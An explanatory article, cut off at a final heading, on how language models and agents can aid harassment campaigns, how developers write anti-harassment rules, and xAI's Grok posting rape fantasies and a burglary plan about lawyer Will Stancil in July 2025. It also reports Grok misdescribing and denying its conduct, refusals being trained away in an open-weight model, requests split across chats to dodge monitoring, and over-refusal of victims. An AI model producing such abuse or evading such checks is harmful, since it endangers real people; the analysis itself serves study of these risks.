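# Language models and targeted harassment: threats, smears and coordinated abuse of named people

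## What a harassment campaign is and where a language model enters it

Language models are computer programs that produce text in response to written instructions. Most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer one message at a time. Agents, a newer kind of product, equip the same sort of model with tools to browse websites, send messages or publish posts with little supervision. People have used both chatbots and agents to write threats, insults and false accusations aimed at a named person, and to run attacks on that person from many accounts. Developers try to make their models refuse such work, but also want them to help with angry letters, bad reviews and political jokes, which can look much the same.

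### The terms

Harassment is conduct, usually repeated, that is aimed at a particular person and serves to distress, frighten, humiliate or silence them. PEN America's *Defining Online Harassment*, a glossary for writers and journalists, requires the targeting to be "pervasive or severe". A single death threat can be severe enough, and insults become harassment when they keep arriving. In one of the glossary's cases, a man pursued a freelance science journalist online for fifteen years and eventually stole her identity.

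A threat is a statement that the speaker intends to harm someone. The writer Jessica Valenti left social media for a time in 2016 after strangers threatened to rape and kill her five-year-old daughter.

A smear is a false or misleading claim spread to damage someone's reputation. Harrison Dupré's *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking* describes a ChatGPT user who came to believe that acquaintances were helping the FBI and CIA with surveillance. The user repeatedly tagged them in posts accusing them of serious crimes.

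In a pile-on, many accounts attack one person at the same time, whether or not anyone organised it. The Law Commission's *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), which proposed reforms to the criminal law in England and Wales, gives the example of hundreds of people writing to the British MP Jess Phillips that they "would not" rape her.

Doxxing means publishing someone's address, phone number or other private details against their will. According to PEN America, two *New York Times* reporters had to flee their homes after someone posted their addresses in retaliation for their coverage of the police officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri.

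### Why repetition matters

Acts that seem trivial one by one can frighten a person when they keep coming from the same source. Lawyers call such a series a course of conduct, and courts judge it as a whole, even though each act alone might be lawful. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Stalking or Harassment* requires conduct on at least two occasions, but the acts need not be of the same kind. The Service notes elsewhere that a phone call, a meeting, an email and a tweet may together be enough. Incidents are harder to treat as one course of conduct when they are few and far apart.

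US federal law uses the same idea. The stalking statute, section 2261A in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers a person who intends to harass or intimidate someone and uses the internet for a course of conduct. That conduct must either put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. WomensLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2266. Definitions* gives the legal meaning of "course of conduct" as a pattern of two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose".

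The British guidance also warns that stalkers sometimes break up the abuse with apparently loving acts, and says prosecutors should consider whether those acts are part of the course of conduct. A birthday greeting from a former partner is usually harmless but occasionally alarming, and its wording alone doesn't show which it is.

Pile-ons don't fit the idea of a harassment campaign well, because each participant may send only one message. The Law Commission found that existing law covers some coordinated pile-ons but that prosecutions seem rare. It decided against a specific offence for pile-ons because they can involve thousands of messages a minute, more than any police force could handle. It instead recommended a general offence, which could also cover someone who knowingly joins a pile-on already under way.

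That proposal also bears on the line between harassment and criticism. The Commission wanted courts to look less at categories of content, such as "grossly offensive", and more at consequences. Courts would ask whether the message was likely to cause serious distress to someone likely to see it, whether the sender intended that distress, and whether the sender had a reasonable excuse, bearing in mind whether the message was meant as a contribution to a matter of public interest. Under the older rules, prosecutors had charged a man over a Twitter joke about blowing up an airport. The answers to the proposed questions depend on who is writing to whom and why, but a language model usually has only the text and whatever context the user chooses to reveal.

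### How common online harassment was before chatbots

The most useful American baseline is a Pew Research Center survey of 10,093 US adults from September 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The State of Online Harassment* (Vogels, 2021) reports that 41% had experienced at least one of six kinds of harassment online. The most common were name-calling (31%) and deliberate embarrassment (26%). Fourteen per cent had received physical threats, and 11% had been harassed over a sustained period. A quarter of all adults had experienced at least one of the forms Pew classed as severe, which were physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment and sustained harassment. That share had been 15% in 2014 and 18% in 2017, so severe harassment was already growing before ChatGPT was released.

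Later surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so their results do not form a single trend. *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that 22% of US adults had suffered severe harassment on social media in the previous twelve months, up from 18% a year earlier. The ADL listed possible contributors, including the aftermath of the Hamas attack of October 2023, weaker enforcement by platforms and new AI tools, but did not try to separate their effects.

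Survey figures for online abuse and harassment fell in Australia. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* reports that 24.9% of 10,593 internet users suffered such abuse or harassment within a year. Roy Morgan (2026), which did the interviews, gives 24.6%, down 2.5 percentage points from 2024. Much of the fall came from fewer unsolicited sexual images, and the category also includes online impersonation, so the overall figure is only a rough guide to targeted campaigns.

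By contrast, 27% of women in a survey of 10,000 American women reported online abuse, a rise of 17% on the previous year, according to SecurityBrief US's *Survey finds sharp rise in online abuse of US women* (2026). One of the survey's two sponsors, Incogni, sells privacy services. According to the other sponsor's summary, the National Organization for Women's *Online Abuse of Women Escalating*, strangers were the most frequent abusers, but over 40% of victims said someone they knew personally had targeted them.

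The figures are far higher for people in public roles. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) found in *Tipping point* that 70% of 641 women working in journalism, activism and human rights had experienced online violence in the course of their work. They recruited respondents through professional networks and caution that the results do not generalise. Among women journalists, the share was 75%, compared with 73% when the same question was asked in 2020, which is not a statistically significant difference. The share who connected online violence with attacks or abuse offline rose from 20% to 42%. UN Women's *The goal is silence* (2026) reports that 45% of the women journalists and media workers among the respondents censor themselves on social media to avoid abuse.

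About 24% of the women Posetti and colleagues surveyed said AI had played a part in the violence against them. The question covered every AI technology, including fake images and video, and the answers depended on what the victims knew. A victim may be able to tell that a video is doctored, but she has little way to tell whether a person or a model wrote an insult.

None of these surveys shows a jump in harassment that can be attributed to chatbots. They are also poorly suited to detecting one, because they count victims, so a woman who receives five hundred messages counts the same as one who receives five.

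### The steps of a campaign

In one of Harrison Dupré's cases, a chatbot supplied text and encouragement, and a man did everything needed to get the text to his fiancée's neighbours. The woman told Harrison Dupré that he had spent months discussing their relationship with ChatGPT, which produced diagnoses of personality disorders and accusations of manipulation. He bombarded her with screenshots of them. After moving out, he published several videos and images a day, and in some of the videos he seemed to read from AI-written scripts. He set up a TikTok account for the purpose, posted intimate images of her, disclosed the names and ages of her teenage children and followed other pupils at their school.

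A campaign of this sort has six steps, though they seldom come in a neat order.

| Step | What a chatbot can do | What an agent can do | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and researching a target | Summarise what the user pastes in; search the web in some products | Run many searches and collect the results | The grievance, and private knowledge of the target |
| Writing | Draft any kind of text | The same | A request |
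| Tailoring to the person | Work in details from the user | Work in details from its own searches | Knowledge of what will hurt |
| Distributing | Nothing beyond the draft | Post or send through accounts it can use | Accounts, followers, sometimes paid helpers |
| Keeping it up | Help for as long as the user returns | Continue on a schedule | New accounts when platforms close the old ones |
| Reacting to replies | Draft an answer once the user pastes the reply in | Pick up the reply and answer it | Any response in person |

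A person normally chooses the target, but a chatbot can strengthen the underlying grievance when friends might have challenged it. Harrison Dupré identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, fed a user's fixation on a real person. Alan Underwood, a clinical psychologist at the UK's National Stalking Clinic, told her that a chatbot offers an outlet with very little risk of rejection or challenge. The next step is researching the target, where a former partner starts with an advantage over any search tool because he already knows the target's address, family and sore points.

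A chatbot saves harassers the most labour in writing and tailoring messages, because the user need not be fluent, patient or especially angry. It helps less with distribution. In Pew's survey, three-quarters of the targets said that their most recent harassment had happened on social media, where a message needs an account to post it and followers to spread it. Before language models, organisers bought that reach or automated it crudely. PEN America mentions influencers in Kenya who took money to harass politicians' opponents around the 2017 election, and a flood of emails from automated accounts that shut down the servers of the news organisation ProPublica in the same year. Harassers can also get other people to act against the victim. The Crown Prosecution Service lists tactics such as making spurious complaints to the authorities and tricking other internet users into threatening the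 victim.

An agent differs most from a chatbot at the persistence and reaction steps, because nobody has to prompt the agent for each message. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated these steps by having one model play a harasser and another play the victim for up to ten turns, on the reasoning that real abusers adapt to their victims' responses and escalate in small steps. The simulated harassers kept up the abuse, and some grew more aggressive as the exchange went on. But the simulated victim could not block the sender or call the police, and both models in the study are now old.

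Some stalking requires a person to be physically present, so a language model cannot carry it out. The English statute's examples include following someone, loitering near them and interfering with their property. Doxxing connects online abuse to physical stalking, because a published address lets a stranger who has only read about the target turn up at their door.

### Where a developer can intervene

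When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer has three opportunities to stop a harasser. They differ mainly in how much activity the developer examines: a single message, a conversation, or an account's use over time.

The first is the model's trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and it then tends to decline similar ones from the public. The model can base a refusal on anything in the current conversation, including the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. If a user spends an hour complaining about a former girlfriend and then asks for an anonymous note to "a friend", the model can take the earlier complaints into account. It doesn't have her side of the story or a record of what the user did with yesterday's letter, though some products carry over notes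 from earlier conversations, which give it slightly more context. The model can also refuse legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, it may decline to help a victim write a statement to the police because she has to quote the kind of threats it has learned to avoid.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that score the text going into or coming out of the main model and block whatever scores too high. They work even when a user has gotten around the main model's refusals. Many score one message at a time, or a message with a few lines before it. This works for explicit death threats but much less well for smears, because a politely worded false accusation reads like a true one. It doesn't work at all for an unwanted birthday greeting, because the text is harmless on its own.

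Account monitoring covers the longest period. Automated checks and human reviewers look at what one customer has done over days or months, and the developer can warn the customer, close the account or go to the police. The basis for this is the usage policy, which every customer accepts. Only monitoring gives the developer a record close to what a court would examine, such as forty conversations about the same woman, none of them alarming alone. By then, however, the model has usually written the text. Monitoring is also limited to the account. A user can open another one under a different name or go to a competitor, and the developer does not normally see what the user posts on social media. If a hundred strangers each ask for a single nasty message about the same politician, the pile-on is spread over a hundred ordinary-looking accounts.

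None of the three safeguards can be relied on when someone privately runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply. The trained refusal comes with the files, but the user can train it away. Padhi and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and its already low refusal rate in their simulated exchanges fell from between 11% and 13% to just over 1%. The remaining checks on a harasser with such a model are the police and the platforms that carry the messages.

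## How AI developers write the rule against harassment

Developers have to decide which requests count as harassment before they can train a model to refuse them. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, a long document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Most developers publish only a list of forbidden uses. The Spec also has short worked examples, usually with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply to the same request, which show much more clearly what the company allows.

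OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and announced the newest on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups its guidance around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully follow the document.

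The rules on abuse and hatred are older than the five values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of 27 October 2025, sets them out with examples, and they have probably changed little since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning the abuse rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the October 2026 edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. However, OpenAI's release note for the October 2026 edition, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" without listing them. The abuse rule is a default, so its present wording may differ in detail.

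### Levels of authority

A user, the company whose app they are using, and OpenAI may want different things from the same conversation. OpenAI therefore ranks their instructions in what it calls a chain of command, and it also ranks each rule in the Spec. An instruction can override a rule only if it ranks at least as high as the rule.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Rules that bear on harassment |
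|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Hateful content about protected groups; illicit behaviour; private information; targeted political manipulation |
| System | OpenAI | Obeying applicable law |
| Developer | The company that built the app, or OpenAI | Giving legal information without definitive legal advice |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly, or anyone above | Abuse, harassment and negativity toward individuals |
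| Guideline | The user, even by implication, or anyone above | Tone and style |

A user must ask directly to lift the rule against abuse, but can lift the guideline against swearing, which is one level lower, implicitly. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, permits swearing but not abuse. A comedy app can switch on insults for all its customers, and a bank can forbid its chatbot to insult anyone, even a customer who asks for it.

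Instructions in text that the model merely reads have no authority. If an agent opens a web page containing an instruction to denounce a particular blogger, it should treat that instruction as information about the page.

OpenAI deliberately keeps the root level small. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company compares AI to basic internet infrastructure and argues that rules that might limit intellectual freedom should exist only where the whole range of users needs them. The company judged that a rule against hatred of protected groups met that test but a rule against ordinary cruelty did not.

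### The rules on abuse and hatred

Under the heading "Don't engage in abuse", OpenAI tells the model to avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals". The rule does not apply when someone explicitly asks for such material and no other rule forbids it.

In one example, a user hates a coworker for typing slowly. The acceptable reply sympathises with the user's frustration, while the unacceptable one makes a sarcastic remark about how hard the coworker must find it to remember where the keys are. The user was only complaining, so the model would be adding the contempt unprompted.

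In another example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him. OpenAI wants it to comply, and the sample reply jokes about his height and hairline. A refusal counts as a violation because the professor explicitly asked for the roast and no instruction above the user level prohibits it.

The root rule on hateful content covers slurs, insults and demeaning language about protected characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. In one example, a user says he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and is running out of ideas. The model should decline to write the taunts, even if he asks again or more explicitly, and offer to help him get laughs without putting anyone down.

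In two examples about roommate advertisements, what the model should write depends on the protected category. It should write an advertisement for a flat in Brooklyn that excludes parents, but it should leave out a line excluding white people. The model can quote or analyse hateful material for educational purposes. It can also attack a practice such as conversion therapy, because that criticises the practice and not the people who belong to a religion.

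These examples leave out the most common kind of harassment, in which a user asks for cruelty toward an absent person on unprotected grounds. Suppose the schoolboy's tormentor asks for jokes about the boy's large ears. The hate rule no longer applies, because big ears are not a protected characteristic, and the abuse rule makes an exception for explicit requests. In the examples under the abuse rule, the coworker's critic never asks for an insult, and the professor asks for jokes about himself. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

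The Spec includes an example of a hostile letter to a named private person, but under a different rule, the root-level ban on targeted manipulation of political views. A user wants a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to stop him supporting the mayor. The model should refuse and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. The ban doesn't cover emotional cruelty in general, so it wouldn't apply if the user wanted to exploit the same insecurities to make John sell his house.

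In a related example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI allows general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Someone could use the same trick to get a roast, by posing as a short, balding professor and sending the jokes to the real one. OpenAI accepts that risk for roasts, presumably because a joke obtained this way usually does little harm, though it could do more if the professor received one every day.

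### Other rules that apply to a cruel letter

If a man asks for a letter telling his former wife, by name, that her friends pity her and her children will leave her, his explicit request overrides OpenAI's default against abuse. Because the letter has nothing to do with politics or a protected group, whether the model writes it then depends on rules that OpenAI designed mainly for other purposes.

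The most important rule here is OpenAI's root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. The model should refuse when a user indicates an illicit intention, even if it would give another user the same help. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb should get the calculation and a short safety note, but one who wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives should get a refusal. By the same reasoning, if a man asks for a nasty letter to his former wife and says he wants her too frightened to leave her house, the model should decline, because he has stated an intention close to the crime of stalking. If he doesn't state his purpose, the model sees a request for one letter, which may well be lawful on its own, and any earlier letters may be in another chat or app.

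The privacy rule, also at the root level, covers a narrower part of the problem. The model should not provide private information about people, even if that information is online. It may give out the office number of the mayor of Toronto but not her personal mobile number. So the former husband shouldn't get his ex-wife's new address from the model's web search. The rule doesn't cover a letter that uses only what he already knows, which is a great deal after a marriage. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition's explanation of what root rules are for puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information, which makes the protection against doxxing more prominent.

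OpenAI's usage policies, which are separate from the Spec, forbid using the company's services for threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation. The October 2025 version makes no exception for explicit requests. The husband's letter may breach these policies because of its purpose, even if the model is right to write it under the Spec. OpenAI knows that the two documents differ. It explains in the Spec that some misuse, such as spamming and scamming, is difficult to address through the model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the text afterwards.

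OpenAI also separates enforcement from the model, which must not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. It therefore shouldn't warn the target or contact the police on its own. Instead, the company uses automated monitoring to find possible breaches of its usage policies. After a human review, it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This arrangement prevents a chatbot from reporting someone because it misunderstood a single message.

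A model can also push back without refusing. OpenAI compares it to a conscientious employee, who may politely object but respects the user's final decision. The October 2026 edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, mentions a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess that the user will regret the email as a decision the user has already made. This could be more useful than a refusal for someone who is merely furious, but a determined stalker can ignore it.

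### Assuming good intent, and text the user supplies

When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to assume the better interpretation and never to ask users to explain their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, asking whether the user plans to build one counts as a violation. The model may still ask questions that help it do the work, such as who will read a letter or how formal it should be.

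The ban on screening questions gives up little reliable information, even though intention is what separates a harassing message from a harmless one. A stalker can say that the letter is for a novel. Such questions also force an honest person who has just described a painful divorce to answer an accusation. OpenAI accepts that some people will exploit the assumption of good intent. It tells the model to give a shopkeeper a list of common shoplifting methods to watch for, although a thief could use the same list. It treats the thief's deception as human misuse, to be dealt with under its usage policies.

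The model should still use evidence that the user volunteers, such as earlier complaints about the woman who is to receive an anonymous note. The new section on context and memory in the October 2026 edition could help with this. The examples in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* concern discretion. In one, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the model plans a birthday outing for him without mentioning his sobriety in the invitation. The model has to keep Leo's secret even though he isn't the customer.

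OpenAI's rules allow the model to translate, summarise, classify or correct the grammar of text the user provides, even if the model would not write that text from scratch. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material and could process it with simpler tools, so the additional risk is small. The exception also covers private information. For example, a user can upload an alumni directory and get back a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers.

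This exception helps victims of harassment. A woman who has received two hundred abusive messages in a language she reads badly can ask the model to translate them, sort them by date and summarise them for the police, including any slurs. A harasser can also use it to correct his own letter, but the exception has limits. The model may not add new forbidden material, and the rule on illicit behaviour still forbids it to improve a user's plans or invent them. If he pastes in a threat and asks for better grammar, the model should refuse once the criminal purpose is clear.

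The limits are harder to apply to paperwork for a harassment campaign. For instance, ChatGPT polished status reports for a Chinese police harassment programme, and the text described abuse that other people were carrying out. Editing such a report helps an organisation that insults people and reveals their addresses, even though the edits themselves do neither.

### The policies of other developers

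Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise has one document for customers and another for the model. The September 2025 version of its *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully or harass individuals, and separately forbids coordinating the harassment of a person or group. The second prohibition covers someone who organises a pile-on without writing any of the insults.

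*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document for its model, relies much less on specific rules. Harassment is not on its short list of absolute prohibitions, which includes help with mass-casualty weapons and child sexual abuse material. For most other requests, Claude has to weigh considerations such as how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the affected person consented, and how much difference its help would make. Anthropic also suggests imagining all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 Spec widened the difference. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would weigh the former wife's interests directly when deciding how to respond to the request for the cruel letter, but the result is harder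 to predict from the document.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is worded more broadly. It prohibits content that facilitates harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or "the insulting of others", which could cover almost any roast. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services similarly prohibits threats, insults, demeaning language and stalking, among other things.

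Meta attached an acceptable use policy to Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models. The policy prohibits harassment, threats, bullying, defamatory content and fake reviews, but Meta is unlikely to notice if someone running the models privately breaks it. The January 2025 acceptable use policy from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the loosest of the group. xAI asks users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect others' privacy, and leaves more of the detail to the model's guardrails.

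All these customer policies cover the worst cases. They define harassment in a few words or not at all, so they give little help with a letter that is angry but justified.

### A tenant's six requests

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit without giving a reason, and the tenant asks a chatbot for six pieces of writing.

The tenant starts with a letter to the landlord that describes what happened, demands the money by a certain date and mentions the small claims court. The landlord may find it unpleasant, but the letter is signed, concerns a real dispute and goes to the person who can settle it. All the policies allow it. Under OpenAI's default on legal topics, the model should give information without definitive advice and, where appropriate, suggest a qualified professional. The model cannot find out whether the tenant wrecked the kitchen, and under the assumption of good intent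 it doesn't have to, but it should not invent damage reports or promises to strengthen the case.

A bad review has a wider audience and a different purpose, which is to warn future tenants. Truth matters more here because readers who have never met the landlord will rely on the review, and a false accusation may be defamatory. The model can help the tenant keep to dates, sums and first-hand experience. Whether "He kept my deposit and ignored three emails" is criticism or a smear depends on whether it happened, which the model can't tell from the wording. None of the developers bars honest negative reviews, but they can't expect their models to check whether this one is true.

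The tenant then asks for a satirical poem in which the landlord keeps deposits in a cave and sleeps on them like a dragon. Nobody will take this as a factual claim, so it doesn't matter that it isn't literally true. Under OpenAI's rules, the explicit request overrides the default against abuse, but jokes about the landlord's religion would conflict with the hate rule, even if they were playful. A strict reading of Google's wording on insults might exclude the poem, but the artistic exception supports allowing it. Anthropic's model has to use judgement and would have little reason to refuse. The poem is satire if it's for friends, but the assessment could change if the tenant put a new one through the landlord's letterbox every night, which looks like a campaign of harassment.

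An anonymous letter to the landlord's employer is the hardest of the six. Every sentence in it may be true, but the employer cannot return the deposit, so the likeliest purpose is to embarrass the landlord at work or get him fired. Anonymity makes it harder for him to answer, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since a tenant who still lives in the building may fear eviction. The choice of recipient is better evidence of intent. An anonymous report to the housing authority would be an ordinary complaint. A letter to the employer might be one too if the landlord worked there as a housing inspector, but if he works as a dentist, it is mostly a way to punish him.

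No OpenAI rule clearly forbids the letter to the dental practice. Its model could write the letter and add that the tenant may regret it, as with the angry email. Under the constitution, Claude would have to weigh the threat to the landlord's livelihood against the tenant's reasons for writing. All the companies' usage policies would apply if the letter were part of an effort to intimidate the landlord, but that is hard to establish from a single draft.

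Forty reviews by invented tenants are easier to judge. Even if they all accurately described what happened to the one real tenant, they would deceive readers about who wrote them and how many people had the same experience. If forty tenants had lost their deposits, forty reviews would be useful evidence. Meta's policy explicitly forbids fake reviews, and OpenAI's usage policies cover spam. An airline example from the October 2026 Spec, described by Clubic, suggests how an OpenAI model should handle the request. A user tells the model to get a $150 change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

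The model can still help the tenant recover the money. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model declines the forgery but offers help with an appeal. It could likewise decline to write reviews from fake tenants and offer to help with one honest review and a court form. A user could easily disguise the plan by asking for each of the forty bad reviews in a separate chat. Each request would be acceptable on its own, and only account monitoring is likely to connect them. An agent may have the whole plan in one place, and Mowshowitz notes a new instruction that the model should not get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent therefore couldn't hand each review to a separate sub-agent and treat the reviews as harmless individually.

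The last request is for a short note telling the landlord that the tenant wants his deposit and knows which school the landlord's daughter attends. The note may be true and signed, and it goes to the same person as the complaint letter. It is intimidating because it includes a private detail about a child that has nothing to do with the deposit and whose only apparent use is to frighten her father.

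OpenAI's privacy rule might not settle this request, because the tenant named the school himself and the model wouldn't be revealing anything to him. OpenAI's root rule on illicit behaviour is a stronger ground for refusal, provided the model recognises the veiled threat in a sentence with no violent words. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft prohibit intimidation in their policies, Meta prohibits threats, and xAI's general ban on harming people also supports refusal.

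Some of the facts that decide these cases appear in the request, such as the recipient, the private detail and the invented names. Better wording in a refusal rule cannot reveal the others, such as whether the accusation is true or whether the tenant has already sent twenty letters.

### Whether the rules restrict lawful speech

A defender of free speech could object that these documents impose one company's standards of politeness on people who are doing nothing illegal. The law protects much insulting, unfair and hateful speech, especially in the United States. If a few companies provide the writing tools that most people use, their rules may affect public debate more than many laws do, even though no legislature voted for them.

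OpenAI shares part of this worry. When it revised the Spec in February 2025, it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. A year later, OpenAI argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of society's good would mean adjudicating morality at a very broad level. It follows from that position that the rule on abuse should sit at the user level, where OpenAI prefers politeness but lets the user switch it off with a sentence. OpenAI also publishes its rules, so critics can tell whether a refusal was intended or a mistake. Someone the model refuses to help can still write the letter without it.

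This reply works well for the abuse rule but less well for the root rules. A user cannot switch off the ban on hateful content, although much of what it covers is lawful in the United States. The ban on political targeting also restricts ordinary canvassing. People have always chosen arguments to suit their listener, but OpenAI's model is supposed to decline to tailor a letter about abortion to 32-year-old Black men, even if every statement in it is accurate. OpenAI justifies this as caution while models become more persuasive. That concern is about scale, since a program can write a different letter to each of a million voters, but the rule applies equally to someone writing a single letter.

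The October 2026 edition partly strengthens the objection and partly weakens it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI added a principle about following relevant social norms, which raises the question of whose norms apply when a Texan and a Japanese user ask for the same rude letter. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that replies should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences.

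People who work with victims might object that a default any user can turn off gives too little protection to a person who isn't in the conversation and never agreed to the joke. The abuse rule, as OpenAI worded it in 2025, doesn't distinguish between a request to be roasted and a request to humiliate a named private individual, even though only the professor, not his students, can consent to jokes about his hair. OpenAI could answer the objection by treating the two requests differently, without banning insults in general.

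## Grok's posts about Will Stancil, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minneapolis lawyer, and advice on breaking into his home. It posted them on X (formerly Twitter), Elon Musk's social network, in response to requests from other users. Musk's AI company, xAI, had changed Grok's instructions the night before.

*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) describes Stancil, who was 39, as a regular poster on urban planning and politics. He had run for the Minnesota House as a Democrat in 2024 and had nearly 102,000 followers, according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan*. He was not a private individual, so people were entitled to mock his opinions.

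### The posts

That day Grok was also praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Stancil was one of the first to raise the alarm, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). The Independent reports that users targeted him after he highlighted another violent post by the bot. In at least one thread, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Will Stancil Rape Threats / Lawsuit*, users began by asking Grok to "roast" him and ended up with replies that hinted at sexual assault. OpenAI's rules would also allow a roast, so the first request in that thread was not an obvious one to refuse.

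The break-in request was much easier to recognise. A user asked Grok for a plan to enter Stancil's home at night, and asked whether he himself risked catching HIV if he didn't use a condom. Mediaite's *X User Threatens Lawsuit After Elon Musk's 'Grok' AI Gives Step-by-Step Instructions* reports that Grok listed equipment and steps, and estimated from Stancil's posting history when he was likely to be asleep. Grok added that burglary is a felony and that this was only fantasy, but the advice was just as usable.

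Other users asked for descriptions of his murder and for ways to hide a body. By Stancil's count, there were hundreds of these posts by the end of the day. X later deleted many of them, so his screenshots are an important part of the record.

Stancil asked Grok why it would not have written such things two days earlier. It replied that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed back the woke filters". Many news reports repeated this answer, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. When CNN asked about the posts the next day, Grok denied threatening Stancil, as Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*.

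Grok appeared to stop posting text on Tuesday afternoon, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and its official account said that night that the company was removing inappropriate posts. The Independent found the break-in advice still online on Wednesday morning.

### What xAI had changed

xAI changed Grok's system prompt twice in a few days. The first change was public. Over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company added a line to its published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims.

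The second change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*, an update to the code around the bot accidentally restored old instructions. The instructions stayed in force for 16 hours, from about 1 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Tuesday in Minneapolis.

To find the cause, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the problem goes away. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces the results. xAI blamed three instructions:

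- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its core values and to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. This would help explain why the abuse escalated. If a thread already contained three violent jokes about Stancil, an instruction to match its tone made a fourth more likely, and that joke then became part of the context for the next request.

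The explanation is incomplete, because none of the three lines mentions violence and a blunt person replying in kind would not normally write a burglary plan. xAI said in its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the model's trained refusals were weak enough for a few sentences about tone to override them. OpenAI's root rule on illicit behaviour is meant to prevent such overrides.

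Outside experts suggested other causes. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, suspected the "politically incorrect" line from the weekend, which was not among the three that xAI blamed. He and another researcher also pointed to training data from extremist forums. Neither had direct knowledge of xAI's methods, and the public record did little to settle the question. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

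xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and would publish the new prompt. It had already announced on 8 July that it was taking action to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a filter might have caught the praise of Hitler, but a burglary plan need not contain a slur or mention anyone's religion.

### A pile-on through one account

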